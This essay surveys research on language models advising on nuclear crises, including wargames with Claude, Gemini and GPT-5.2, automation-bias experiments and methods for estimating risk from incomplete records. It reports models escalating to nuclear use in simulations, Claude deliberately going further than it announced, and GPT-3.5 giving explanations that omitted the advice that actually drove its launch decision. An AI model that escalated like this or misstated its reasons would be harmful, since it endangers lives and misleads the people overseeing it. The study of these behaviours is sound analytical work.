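Nine of the games had no deadline and could last 40 turns. The other twelve had a deadline on a set turn between the 12th and the 20th, when whoever held more territory won. Deadlines hardly changed the average level of Claude's or Gemini's actions. GPT-5.2's average was 78 without a deadline, roughly a full-scale conventional assault, and 200 with one, above moving tactical nuclear weapons to the front. It reached the tactical threshold in one of its six appearances without a deadline and in all eight with one. Against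 the other two models, it lost all four games without a deadline and won six of the eight with one.

The deadlines came with different stories, so they may not be the whole cause. In one story, a defeated government would face imprisonment or execution, and the prompt included the line "all options must be considered". But Payne also mentions that GPT-5.2 tended to de-escalate in earlier rounds of a story about an imminent enemy first strike, where nothing enforced the deadline. This suggests that the deadline itself mattered.

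Payne also added accidents. Whenever a model chose a nuclear option, even a signal, there was a 5 to 15 percent chance that the program would move the action one to three steps up the ladder. The program disclosed the accident only to the side that had it. The 46 accidents occurred in 18 of the 21 games and caused two of the three all-out nuclear wars. GPT-5.2 had chosen a final warning in one of those two games and a series of tactical strikes in the other. Only Gemini chose all-out war deliberately.

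*Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that accidents could only make actions more aggressive. That rule was a reasonable way to study how models handle accidents, but it makes the totals a poor measure of what the models chose to do. If the table counted only chosen actions, GPT-5.2's 14 percent in the bottom row would be zero.

The models did misjudge each other's accidents. No model ever told its opponent that a move had been unintended, and opponents treated accidents as deliberate aggression, an error that makes an adversary look more dangerous than it is.

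### What the 95 percent measures

The tournament is best known for a 95% figure, but accounts differ on what it measures. King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) applies it to signaling in the headline but quotes Payne applying it to tactical nuclear use. Both versions come from the paper. Both sides used nuclear signaling in 20 of the 21 games, and at least one side reached the tactical threshold in 20 of the 21. The game that stayed below that threshold was GPT-5.2 against itself, which ran for 40 turns without either side going beyond the lowest nuclear signal.

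But "tactical use" covers every action numbered 450 or higher, including two threats against cities in which no weapon goes off. Some crossings of that threshold may also have been accidental, so models may have deliberately used nuclear weapons in fewer than 20 games.

The 95 percent figure is also a share of games, whereas the under 2 percent rate of nuclear use that Jensen and colleagues found with single questions is a share of answers. Payne's games contained about 31 decisions each. If every decision carried an independent 2 percent chance of nuclear use, 47 percent of games would include it at least once. Reaching 95 percent would take a chance of about 9 percent per decision. According to the LessWrong post's reading of one of Payne's charts, even the most aggressive model took actions at or above the tactical threshold at most 11 percent of the time. The gap between the two studies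 is therefore roughly fivefold per decision, rather than the nearly fiftyfold gap suggested by comparing 95 percent with 2 percent.

Several features of the games could account for the rest. Opponents retaliated, so one nuclear strike made another more likely. The scoring rewarded whichever side escalated further, and accidents only increased escalation. The benchmark's single questions have no score, opponent or last turn. GPT-5.2, which was tested in both studies, almost never chose nuclear use in the benchmark but crossed the tactical nuclear threshold in every game with a deadline. The benchmark is closer to an officer asking a model one question on a quiet day, and the games are closer to a staff consulting it every few hours as a crisis worsens.

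### What the models expected of each other

The forecasts bear more directly on whether models underestimate escalation. This table compares them with what opponents did, in points on Payne's ladder.

| | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasts within 50 points | 66% | 51% | 59% |
| Average size of error | 85 | 149 | 97 |
| Average bias (plus means the opponent was more aggressive than forecast) | −6 | −55 | +43 |
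| Forecasts at least 200 points too low | 6% | 8% | 11% |

GPT-5.2 expected too much restraint on average, Gemini expected too little, and Claude was close to neutral. Payne thinks GPT-5.2 projected its own caution onto its opponents. When Claude repeatedly went further than it had announced, GPT-5.2 attributed this to "poor self-calibration", although Claude's explanations of its moves show that it was exploiting the surprise.

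Part of the pattern could have a simpler explanation. GPT-5.2 mostly faced the two more aggressive models, while they played many of their games against GPT-5.2. A forecaster that expected the same middling move from every opponent would also have been too optimistic when playing as GPT-5.2 and too pessimistic when playing as Gemini. The scale also matters, because everything from a diplomatic protest to all-out conventional war fits within 97 points, while a single nuclear step can cover 150, so a few missed nuclear moves can dominate an average.

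Averages also hide forecasting errors at decisive moments. In one game, Claude was about a point short of victory on turn 11 of 12. GPT-5.2 had earlier made a nuclear threat and not followed through, which Claude took as a sign that "their resolve may be cracking". Claude forecast that GPT-5.2 would conduct a nuclear test as a demonstration, but GPT-5.2 threatened Claude's cities instead and won. In another game, GPT-5.2 had spent five turns fighting conventionally, exactly as it had announced. Claude forecast the same for the fifteenth and last turn, but GPT-5.2 launched a tactical nuclear strike and won.

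Gemini made a similar mistake on turn 19 of a 20-turn game. It forecast an all-out conventional attack, citing GPT-5.2's fear of Gemini's nuclear superiority. GPT-5.2 instead chose multiple tactical nuclear strikes, and an accident then escalated these to all-out war. In a much shorter game, Gemini wrote that GPT-5.2's empty warnings "may mask the actual transition to a strategic strike", but still forecast only another threat.

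These cases show, on a small scale, a real problem in learning from history. A run of restraint is evidence of how someone behaves in the conditions in which they showed it. GPT-5.2 had held back while it still had turns left to recover, so its opponents had no example of what it did when it was losing and time was almost up. Their evidence did not overlap with the situation they had to predict. A decision aid that had learned from decades of caution in Moscow or Beijing could make the same mistake about leaders who expected to lose power within a week.

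But the cases don't show that missing records caused the errors. The forecasters could see GPT-5.2's past moves, including the restrained ones, and wrongly assumed the restraint would last. The worry about crisis datasets is almost the reverse, that they don't show restraint. The models also learned about their opponent from the prompt rather than from training on its history. Payne's examples are few, and he picked them because they were dramatic. In the games without a deadline, expecting GPT-5.2 to hold back was correct, and Claude won all three of its games against GPT-5.2 that way.

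The forecasts also cover only an opponent's next move, made at the same time as the forecaster's own. To estimate escalation risk for a commander, a model would have to predict how the opponent would respond to a particular strike.

### Forecasts of real conflicts

Two studies tested models on actual wars, and their results support different conclusions. In *The Limits of LLM Forecasting*, Nemkova (2026) asked Llama 3.3 and GPT-4o whether deaths in a country's armed conflict would rise more than 30 percent above their recent level in a given 30-day period. Nemkova grouped 22 countries by the number of English-language news articles per violent event, which ranged from 0.29 in Myanmar to 63.9 in Israel.

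In the seven least-covered countries, Llama predicted escalation in all 210 test cases, but it happened in only 53. In the four most-covered countries (Belarus, Iran, Israel and Poland), GPT-4o did not predict escalation in any of 120 cases, but it happened in five, including in Israel in October 2023. Llama therefore overpredicted escalation in the countries with the least coverage, the opposite of what one would expect if gaps in the record simply made conflict look safe. However, this gap is in news coverage rather than in records of refused options, and the two may have different effects.

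The main test gave the models very little information, only a country's name and the dates. Nemkova found that a simple statistical formula did better, but the formula received eleven figures about recent fighting. Both models' overall scores fell further when Nemkova added three months of event counts to the prompt, which is harder to attribute to a lack of information.

*When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) tested language models on the first week of the war with Iran, which began after the models' training data ended. At 11 points between February 27 and March 6, the researchers gave the models only the news available at the time. Some models predicted the outbreak. Once the fighting started, the models' early accounts tended to predict quick containment, and only later accounts described a long war of attrition that drew in the region. That early optimism is the kind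 of error at issue, but its size is hard to judge because Li and colleagues present the study as a record of how models reason rather than a forecasting test.

### Four possible causes

People have blamed AI's aggressive advice on the writing it learns from, the goals that game designers set, and its later training on human feedback. A fourth possible cause is that the historical record leaves out options that leaders rejected. Each explanation gives us reason to expect different results.

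| Suspected cause | What it predicts about choices | What it predicts about forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Writing rich in threats and poor in compromise | Escalation in many kinds of game | Opponents seem more determined than they are |
| Goals and rules of the game | Escalation that rises and falls with the rules | No particular error |
| Training on human feedback | Restraint that differs between companies' models and may give way under pressure | Opponents may seem as restrained as the model itself |
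| Refused options missing from the record | Nothing definite, since choices also depend on goals | Options that people refused as too dangerous seem too safe |

### The writing

Panda and Reddie argue that strategic literature favors victory over defeat and that accounts of the private meetings in which officials doubt their own threats rarely reach a model's training text. The total absence of concessions in Payne's tournament fits this argument, but the models' forecasts fit it less well. A model trained on public displays of resolve should overrate its opponents' determination, as Gemini did, but GPT-5.2 presumably learned from much the same books and underrated it.

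Some evidence suggests that models learn different habits from different writing. Touchent had models decide whether to launch nuclear weapons in several languages, and examined Claude Opus's reasoning when its side was losing badly. In Japanese, 80 percent of its answers used the word for defeat and presented restraint as accepting a loss. The English equivalent appeared in 3 percent of its English answers. The Japanese reasoning is close to the tolerance of defeat that Panda and Reddie want strategists to write about. But five of the nine models launched in nearly every condition in both languages, so differences in writing can't fully explain the models' decisions.

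Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, come closer to a test. They reran Rivera and colleagues' eight-nation game with Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training. Giving the model a summary of research on escalation, in 50 words or fewer, cut the average escalation score by 8 percent. Asking it to write down its private thoughts about de-escalation before acting cut the score by 57 percent and eliminated nuclear attacks. Lowering the temperature, which controls how random the model's output is, almost to zero cut the score by 48 percent.

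If the model had escalated because it lacked information about de-escalation, the summary should have helped more than the request to think. The model seems to have been able to produce usable ideas about de-escalation already, but it rarely used them unless asked. The temperature result also suggests that many of its aggressive moves were unlikely choices that came up by chance. Both inferences are tentative. The summary dealt mainly with how adversaries misread signals, and adding a few sentences to a prompt is very different from changing a model's training data.

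Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. They tested one small model with ten runs per setting, which is too little evidence for that conclusion, especially since some escalation remained under every setting. They also didn't check whether the model got better at judging risk or only became more cautious.

### The goals

League and Dawson put two nuclear-armed states with an old border dispute into a crisis and let the models set their own agendas. The states avoided war but carried out nuclear tests as demonstrations. When League and Dawson gave one side, Red, new tactical nuclear weapons, the states avoided even the demonstrations. The models used nuclear weapons only when League and Dawson told Red to resolve the dispute on its terms. They ran each version just a few times. The models also wrote their own moves instead of picking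 from a menu, and League and Dawson don't know which difference from Payne's design mattered.

A larger experiment also suggests that the rules matter. In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026), four models played 80 games under each of several sets of rules. War broke out in 65 percent of the basic games, in 42.5 percent of the games where players could communicate, and in every game where they knew it would last exactly ten rounds.

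Still, the same rules can produce very different games. In Payne's scenario about a country's credibility with its allies, GPT-5.2 played itself for the 40 quiet turns described above, while a game between Claude and Gemini reached a threat against cities and ended in 16 turns. League and Dawson's result is also only partly reassuring, because real commanders have objectives. A user who asks a decision aid for a plan to settle a dispute on favorable terms has given it roughly the instruction that set off the nuclear exchange.

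An earlier experiment shows most clearly that a model can take more risk without estimating that the risk is lower. In *An Analysis of AI Decision Under Risk*, Payne (2025) gave five models a choice between a safe, a moderate and a risky option, all with the same expected result. The prompt stated the odds, and only the story changed, from winning something to avoiding a loss. People tend to gamble more to avoid losses, a pattern that the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky explained with prospect theory.

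The models often did the same. In a border dispute, they matched the rival's military moves, the moderate option, 32 percent of the time when the story was about gains and 75 percent when it was about losses. In a maritime crisis, the share rose from 45 to 75 percent. The odds were stated and didn't change, so misjudged odds are unlikely to explain the difference. Nearly all the scenarios in Payne's later tournament emphasize the consequences of losing, so this focus on losses may have caused some of the escalation there.

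The effect depended heavily on the subject. It was strongest in a story about a sports championship, weak for a business merger and a trade dispute, and reversed for a career change, where the prospect of loss made the models more cautious. It disappeared when Payne removed the story and left only the arithmetic. This is good evidence that the models picked up the habit from how people write about different subjects, so it gives some support to the general idea that writing shapes their choices. It gives much less support to the claim that the writing makes them belligerent, since they chose the riskiest option in 13 of 965 decisions across the military stories.

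### Human feedback

Payne suspects that human ratings of GPT-5.2's replies during its later training made it cautious by default, and that a deadline could overcome this caution. Panda and Reddie reverse the hypothesis, describing it as if human feedback had made models more likely to escalate. Rivera and colleagues found that only the unadjusted version of GPT-4 made nuclear attacks, which fits Payne's reading. GPT-5.2's orders for nuclear strikes also fit it, because they specified that the strikes avoid population centers.

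This explanation could also account for errors in judgment. If training rewards a model for peaceful replies, the model may also predict peaceful behavior from others. It would then underestimate the risk of escalation even if historians had recorded every refusal since 1945. Payne can't confirm this, because OpenAI doesn't publish its training details and he had no version of GPT-5.2 trained without human feedback for comparison. Claude and Gemini have presumably had similar training, but neither showed GPT-5.2's bias.

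### The missing refusals

Payne mentions survivorship bias, which is close to the fourth explanation. Every nuclear crisis on record ended without nuclear use, so the nuclear taboo may be weaker than it looks. A model that learned from those crises might predict that its opponents will hold back under any pressure, much as Claude and Gemini did with GPT-5.2. Rating a refused strike as safe because nobody recorded what it would have caused is a different error, but both lead a model to underestimate escalation.

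No experiment has yet isolated either error. The three models in the tournament presumably learned from largely the same history, yet their forecasts leaned in different directions. This makes it less likely that the record strongly affects every model, but differences in training, opponents and rules could easily hide a modest effect.

Payne's full results, which are online, already include some relevant data. Before every move, the models rated the risk of miscalculation as low, medium or high. Anyone could compare these ratings with how often the opponent answered the next move with greater force. Accidents can't be used to check the ratings, because the program used the ratings to set the chance of an accident.

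## Does keeping a human in charge restore the missing restraint?

Nobody could overrule the software in Payne's tournament or the other experiments on language models, but somebody could in a real crisis. That is the usual reply to the worry about refusals missing from crisis records. The software may have no information about why Petrov or Perroots held back, but the restraint remains if an officer like them still decides.

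Keeping a human in charge could help, because people in a crisis can still notice cues that the record leaves out. A commander who hears doubt in a diplomat's voice can act on it even if no model has learned that such doubt matters. But the commander has to trust that impression over the software's estimate, and some evidence suggests that people don't always do so.

### What governments have promised

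In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need for "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have made similar statements, according to the Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, a fact sheet last reviewed in July 2026. It lists none from Israel or North Korea.

| State | Recent statement | Does it cover the information behind a decision? |
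|---|---|---|
| United States | A human stays "in the loop" for informing and executing the president's decisions (May 2026) | Yes |
| United Kingdom and France | Humans control all actions critical to informing and executing decisions on nuclear use (August 2022) | Yes |
| Pakistan | Supports human control over nuclear use, and endorsed a 2024 summit document with much the same wording as the British and French statement | Yes, through the summit document |
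| China | Humans take ultimate responsibility and control all relevant weapons (November 2025) | No |
| Russia | Human judgment plays a decisive role in the nuclear field (2026) | Not explicitly |
| India | Decisions on nuclear weapons stay under human control (February 2026) | No |

The last column matters because a decision aid affects what leaders know when they decide. Under the Chinese or Indian wording, software could write every assessment that reaches the leader. The American, British and French wording is stronger, but it doesn't specify what the human has to do, so an officer who reads a machine's assessment and passes it on is arguably "in the loop".

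The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI-nuclear nexus* (2025) notes that states have yet to define which actions must stay under human oversight. The European Leadership Network's *Beyond the Rome Declaration* suggests that, at a minimum, leaders should know when AI has produced an assessment, be able to challenge its assumptions and confidence levels, and have the authority and time to disregard it.

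Governments had made little progress on any of this by late 2026. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) notes that they have disavowed launch by algorithm fairly easily but have made no formal commitment to renounce it. In September, the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* reported that the nuclear-weapon states had held no sustained talks on how to apply or enforce the principle.

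On November 19, Xi, Donald Trump and Vladimir Putin declared that nuclear war must never be fought and promised dialogue on nuclear risks. They set no timetable, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration* (Croucher, 2026) does not list AI among the points of agreement.

The Arms Control Association's *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races* reports that a group of laureates has asked for more. They want a treaty against the "reckless integration" of AI into nuclear command, so that "meaningful human control" remains. That phrase could be an obstacle, because Russia has opposed its use in international agreements, arguing that it has no clear legal definition.

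The existing promises also cover only nuclear weapons, but many of the options people declined in past crises did not involve using them. Kennedy refused air strikes, and Perroots advised against raising an alert. A government could let software make either kind of decision without breaking the Biden-Xi understanding.

### Why a government might remove the human

Leaders find it hard to threaten another nuclear power convincingly, because carrying out the threat could destroy their own country. The opponent may expect them to back out at the last moment. Schwartz and Horowitz (2025) argue in *Out of the Loop* that automating the launch could make the threat more believable, because a computer would launch regardless of the consequences unless someone had programmed it to take them into account.

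The Soviet Union partly automated nuclear launch with a system called Dead Hand. Once switched on, it used radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors to look for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. If it detected one and had lost contact with the leadership, it would transfer launch authority to a lower-level official in a bunker. That official could still have refused to launch, so Dead Hand would arguably satisfy most of the promises in the table.

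Schwartz and Horowitz asked 800 British people to imagine that Russia had invaded Estonia in 2030 and threatened a nuclear strike if NATO used missiles or strike aircraft against its forces. Half read that Putin would make the final decision, and half that a computer would. The computer group put the chance of a Russian strike 12.3 percentage points higher, and 20 percent of them strongly opposed NATO using those weapons, compared with 11 percent of the Putin group. In a repeat with milder wording and about 1,060 people, participants again found the automated threat more credible, but the difference in opposition was no longer statistically significant.

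In a version with 117 members of the British Parliament, the MPs thought a nuclear strike about equally likely in both cases, at just under 40 percent, yet their support for crossing the line was about 9 points lower when the launch was automatic. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that when a computer was involved, the MPs may have been less sure of their estimate or may have thought backing down would be easier to justify.

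These results suggest a modest temptation to automate, though they come from an imaginary crisis. People in the first experiment also rated the likelihood of an accidental launch 13 points higher when a computer was in charge, and Schwartz and Horowitz do not recommend such systems. But a government that built one to strengthen its threats would be deliberately removing human restraint.

### An experiment modeled on Petrov's alarm

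More likely, a person would decide with software's help. The danger then is *automation bias*, people's tendency to follow a machine's advice even when other evidence contradicts it. Researchers have documented it in aviation, medicine and military command. An undergraduate thesis looked for it in a situation much like Petrov's.

The 113 participants worked through five imaginary crises between the United States and North Korea. In each, they saw 25 warning indicators and had 105 seconds to estimate the chance of a North Korean nuclear launch and decide whether to strike first. After each of the first four crises, they learned whether North Korea had launched. Two of the three groups also saw a risk assessment that supposedly came from a language model trained on military data, though the experimenter controlled its contents.

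In the fifth crisis, the indicators suggested little danger, but the AI assessment put the chance of an attack at 67 percent and recommended a preemptive strike. Of the people with no AI, 8.8 percent launched a strike, compared with 31.4 percent of those whose AI had been reliable until then. A third group had seen the AI badly exaggerate the danger in one earlier crisis, and only 9.1 percent of them launched. The previously reliable AI therefore seems to have persuaded about a quarter of the people who would otherwise have held back.

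The percentages come from small groups (3 people out of 34, 11 out of 35 and 4 out of 44), so the true gap between the first two could plausibly be anywhere from about 5 to 40 percentage points. Of all participants, 68 percent said they had no significant relevant expertise. Serving officers might be more careful with real lives at stake, or they might trust the system more if it had worked well for years instead of four times. Other research suggests that people with little experience of AI tend to distrust it, while those with moderate experience often rely on it too much.

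No participants received the same advice from a human, so the experiment can't show whether they were deferring to a machine in particular or would have deferred to any adviser with a good record. Some deference to a good record is sensible, but it was less so here because participants could read for themselves the same 25 indicators the AI used. A real warning system would have data that its users couldn't check in time, which would give them a better reason to follow it and make its mistakes harder to catch.

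The AI's mistake also differed from the one that missing refusals might cause. It exaggerated the chance of an enemy attack, whereas a model trained on an incomplete record might understate the danger of one's own strike. People may well defer to a reassuring estimate as readily as to an alarming one, but the experiment didn't test this.

The third group's result is encouraging because it suggests that a single failure during training could make people rely on their own judgment again. But such a failure might also make them ignore the software when it correctly warns that a strike is dangerous.

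The student also gave the survey to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, both now long out of date, ten times in each condition. Without AI advice, neither model launched in the fifth crisis. With advice from the reliable AI, GPT-3.5 launched nine times out of ten and GPT-4 four times. In five of its nine explanations, GPT-3.5 attributed the launch to the indicators and didn't mention the advice, so an officer reading them would not have learned what had changed the decision.

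Across all five crises, both models launched more often than people did, though the difference for GPT-4 narrowly missed statistical significance. Both models also rated three of the five crises as more dangerous than people did. These ratings are evidence against the claim that language models underestimate danger, but they cover only two old models and the danger of being attacked.

### How advice can weaken restraint

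The earlier invented example shows what a similar effect could do. Commanders struck in 310 of 1,000 crises, mostly avoided the volatile ones, and caused 21 escalations. Suppose they also see a model's estimate, based on those recorded strikes, that a strike carries a 6.8 percent risk of escalation. If this reassures a quarter of those who would have declined, they order about 170 more strikes, and escalations rise from 21 to about 56, even though a human makes every decision.

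The damage depends on which commanders the estimate reassures. If commanders in volatile crises ignored it and only a quarter of those who had declined to escalate in stable crises changed their minds, there would be about 27 escalations, and keeping a human in charge would have preserved most of the restraint that mattered.

Software can also affect a decision through the options it lists. People have sometimes avoided war by waiting for more data or making a private concession, and a model could easily omit these options if they left little trace in the documents it was trained on. A leader who sees a short list with a risk figure beside each option may not ask what is missing.

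Generative systems can add scenarios of an adversary's next moves, with maps and animated missile tracks. Critics fear that leaders will mistake a vivid scenario for a forecast, or that repeated simulations of a catastrophe will make it seem normal. They also worry about both sides having such systems. If one side's software predicts an attack and its commanders disperse their aircraft, the other side's software may classify the dispersal as preparation for an attack.

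Software could also miss an adversary's restraint. In 2025, Iran answered American strikes by attacking a US base in Qatar, but planned the attack to avoid casualties. Human analysts recognized this as restraint, whereas software that sorted events by type might have recorded only an attack on a base. A decision aid that made such mistakes would overestimate the danger from the other side. So far, these fears about generative systems rest more on argument and invented scenarios than on measured effects.

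*Towards a better understanding of human bias in nuclear decision-making* (Pogrebna and Paul, 2026) describes a workshop in which analysts, former military advisers and technology developers went through the same simulated nuclear crisis three times under different conditions. One participant feared that leaders might be tempted to take more risks if an AI estimated a low chance of conflict. Others noticed that people treated the AI's output as confirmation when it matched their expectations and tended to set it aside when it didn't. But the AI sometimes exposed hidden assumptions or led groups to consider more alternatives. These are participants' early impressions, and the workshop did not measure how much the AI changed anyone's decisions.

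If trust is that selective, a decision aid may do little to push a cautious leader into a strike, but it could remove the last doubts of a leader who already favored one. The Soviet VRYAN program, an early system that estimated the risk of an American first strike, had a related problem. Schwartz and Horowitz recount that officials fed it selective data that tended to confirm their belief in American aggression, so its estimates seemed to support that belief.

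Singer (2026), in *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might*, doubts that political leaders would follow a machine against their own judgment, because they are too confident in themselves. Chinese rules reserve the launch decision for the chairman of the Central Military Commission, and a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military found none about nuclear decisions. This is a good argument about leaders, but a weaker one about the staff who decide what leaders hear. Petrov and Perroots both held positions of that kind.

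Singer worries more about how little time leaders would have. They have traditionally had 15 to 30 minutes to verify an incoming attack and choose a response. He argues that hypersonic weapons, which use AI-enabled controls to maneuver around sensors, could cut this to less than ten minutes. People under such pressure tend to settle on the first ideas they hear. Many of the most dangerous American proposals came up in the first days of the Cuban missile crisis, and Kennedy's advisers had time to drop them.

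A decision aid that answers at once might leave even less time for doubt, but the evidence is mixed. In a 2024 wargame about Taiwan hosted by the Carnegie Endowment, leaders took longer to decide because they stopped to examine the reasoning behind the AI's recommendations.

### AI as a source of restraint

An AI adviser could also be designed to slow people down. In *A Different Use for Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Weapons Command and Control*, Sankaran (2019) proposed training an algorithm on past false alarms and warning-system failures to look for evidence that an alert was false and produce arguments for restraint. Petrov had to rely partly on a gut feeling, and such an algorithm could give an officer in his position firmer grounds for doubt.

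Training an algorithm on past alarms would avoid the main problem with crisis records, because once an officer dismisses an alarm, everyone soon learns whether missiles arrive. But every past alarm has been false. An algorithm trained only on those alarms could get a perfect score by calling every alarm false, and it would do the same in a real attack. Developers would have to add test launches or simulated attacks, and the algorithm would then be only as good as their guess about what a real attack looks like. An enemy who knew about the algorithm could also try to make an attack resemble a malfunction.

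The political scientists Marcus Holmes and Nicholas Wheeler argue more broadly that AI's "detached and unemotional analysis" could help leaders see a crisis from the adversary's side and find ways to de-escalate. NDM Bench provides a little support for this, since models that rejected the listed options sometimes proposed gentler ones. During a recent confrontation between India and Pakistan, analytic tools also reportedly clarified activity at Pakistani bases, which made it less likely that someone would mistake routine movements for nuclear preparations.

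Human restraint is unreliable, which strengthens the case for such help. Brzezinski was reportedly a minute away from telling Carter about an attack that wasn't happening, and players used nuclear weapons in most games of SIGNAL. Even in the Petrov-style experiment, 3 of the 34 people without AI launched a preemptive nuclear strike when the indicators suggested little danger. Software that dissuaded some of these people would be valuable.

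Selective trust would also limit this benefit. If people set aside advice that contradicts their expectations, a leader who already wants to strike will be the hardest to persuade. And if one bad warning makes people stop following an AI, they may also ignore its advice to wait.

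## How can a decision aid be built and tested when the record hides restraint?

Developers can calculate the range of risks consistent with the record before anyone decides how far to trust a decision aid. In the invented example of 1,000 crises that look alike on paper, commanders struck in 310, and 21 of those strikes led to escalation. Nobody knows what a strike would have done in the other 690. The true risk of a strike could therefore be anywhere from 21 in 1,000 (2.1 percent), if none of those 690 strikes would have led to escalation, to 711 in 1,000 (71.1 percent), if all of them would have.

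Statisticians call these limits worst-case bounds, or Manski bounds after the economist Charles Manski, who began the formal study of them in 1989. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, splits the overall probability into a part that the data reveal and a part that they don't. For the strikes, this gives:

true risk = (0.31 × 6.8%) + (0.69 × risk in the refused crises)

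The risk in the refused crises could be anything from 0 to 100 percent. Because commanders refused 69 percent of the time, the possible range for the overall risk is 69 percentage points wide. Even a million records wouldn't narrow that range if commanders kept refusing at the same rate.

To narrow it, an analyst has to assume something about the refused crises:

| Assumed risk of a strike in the refused crises | Range for the true risk |
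|---|---|
| Anything from 0 to 100 percent | 2.1–71.1% |
| At least as high as in the recorded strikes | 6.8–71.1% |
| One to five times as high | 6.8–25.5% |
| One to two times as high | 6.8–11.4% |
| No higher than in the recorded strikes | 2.1–6.8% |
| The same as in the recorded strikes | 6.8% |

An ordinary outcome model relies on the assumption in the bottom row, though its users are usually not told. Manski considers that assumption rarely credible unless an experiment has assigned the actions at random. He also warns that stronger assumptions make conclusions sharper but less believable. Assuming that the refused crises were at most twice as dangerous would give a usefully narrow range, but that range would exclude the true figure of 16 percent.

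A commander also needs to know the risk of holding back. Suppose that 35 of the 690 refused crises escalated anyway. By the same reasoning, the risk of holding back in all 1,000 crises is between 3.5 and 34.5 percent. A strike could lower the risk of escalation by 32.4 percentage points or raise it by 67.6. The textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) shows that, without further assumptions, the range for such a comparison is as wide as the outcome's whole scale, and calls such ranges "often uninteresting from a practical perspective". The ranges are still useful for showing that any firm answer depends on an assumption.

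*Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) explains how differences between decision-makers can narrow the range of possible risk. If an aggressive commander struck in 80 of 100 crises and 9 of the strikes led to escalation, only 20 results are missing, so the escalation risk of striking in all 100 is between 9 and 29 percent. But this range applies to other commanders' crises only if chance decided who faced which crisis. Bail cases are assigned to judges almost by chance, whereas an adversary may start a crisis because of who is in office. Which officer is on duty when a warning station receives an alarm is closer to chance, so the method would probably work better for studying how officers handle alarms than for studying strikes.

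### Recording refused options

Meeting transcripts, memoirs and exercise logs sometimes reveal why people refused. Researchers could code each refusal as a separate entry in a crisis dataset, which the main datasets don't do now. This is how the best-documented refusal of Able Archer 83 might look:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Option | Raise the real alert level of US air forces in Europe |
| Who raised it | General Billy Minter, as a question to his intelligence chief |
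| Who refused | Leonard Perroots, who advised against it |
| Reason | Not enough evidence to justify it |
| Risk as judged at the time | Not known |
| Result if taken | Unknown |
| Source | Perroots's own account, written in January 1989 |
| Dispute | Whether Soviet leaders feared an attack |

The reason for restraint is the most useful field for a model builder. Perroots thought the evidence was too weak to justify an alert, which is different from thinking that an alert would provoke Moscow. A dataset that recorded only "declined" would not distinguish between these reasons.

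Knowing why commanders refused to strike can narrow the worst-case range considerably. Suppose coders found that commanders refused 500 of the 690 strikes for reasons unrelated to danger, perhaps because the strikes seemed useless or illegal, and refused the other 190 because they feared escalation. An analyst might then assume the 500 were about as dangerous as the recorded strikes, and assume nothing about the 190. The range would shrink from 2.1–71.1 percent to 5.5–24.5 percent. The remaining uncertainty comes entirely from the 190 strikes refused out of fear, because no archive can show what they would have done.

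The entries would also contain errors. Witnesses disagree, as they do about the submarine B-59, and hindsight affects judgments of risk, such as the one McNamara made 30 years after the Cuban crisis. Coders should record the date of each estimate and keep conflicting accounts as separate entries instead of averaging them.

Staffs could avoid some of this by keeping a log of refused options, with a rough probability of escalation, written before they know how a crisis ends. But officers who expect superiors to read the log might act more boldly, as Captain Shumkov did in front of his political officer, or record reasons that make them look good. Sealing the log for some years would reduce this pressure but delay its use.

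Exercises are an easier place to start because less is at stake. ARI, an American advocacy group on AI policy, wants the Department of War to set up a crisis simulation center that would digitize wargame data and require organizers to submit it in a standard format. If that format included rejected proposals and the arguments against them, developers would have far more examples of restraint than the archives hold, though the adversary's responses would still be players' guesses.

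### Software that declines to guess

A decision aid that must give a figure for every option has to invent some of those figures. In *Which Comparisons Can a Clinical Offline RL Benchmark Support?*, Alif, Mustari and Afrin (2026) measured how much the invented figures can matter in medicine. They studied ICU-Sepsis, a test environment that other researchers built from the records of intensive-care patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It sorts patients into 713 conditions, each with 25 possible treatments. Only about one in eight of these combinations appeared more than 20 times in the records, which was often enough to estimate the treatment's results.

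By default, the environment assumes that a rarely used treatment works as well as the average of the common ones for that condition. Under this assumption, choosing treatments at random saves 78 percent of patients, about the same as the doctors' own choices. If the environment instead assumes that every rarely used treatment kills the patient, random choice saves less than 1 percent. The doctors' result also falls, to 42 percent, because they sometimes used such treatments. The records can't show which assumption is closer to the truth.

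Alif and colleagues suggest reporting the whole range of possible outcomes for each strategy and calling one strategy better only if its worst case beats the other's best case. With no assumptions about the rare treatments, this rule settled 6.6 percent of the comparisons that involved them, and 46 percent when they assumed that rare treatments had no hidden benefit. A decision aid built this way would often have to report to a commander that it couldn't rank two options.

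Most cautious methods judge each option by a pessimistic estimate that gets worse as the evidence gets thinner, rather than assuming disaster. Suppose 80 of 400 blockades and 1 of 10 airstrikes led to escalation. Ordinary software would choose the airstrike, because 10 percent is lower than 20. But the record contains so few airstrikes that their true risk could plausibly be as high as 45 percent, while the blockades' could plausibly be no higher than about 24 percent. Cautious software would therefore choose the blockade. *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (2025) compares this to a self-driving car that avoids maneuvers its training data hardly cover.

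Jin, Ren and colleagues (2022), in *Policy learning "without" overlap*, prove that a method of this kind can do well even if people almost never took some of the actions, as long as the record has enough examples of the actions the best strategy would choose in each situation. But their proof assumes that the developer knows the rule behind past decisions and that no hidden cue influenced both those decisions and their results, and neither assumption holds in crises.

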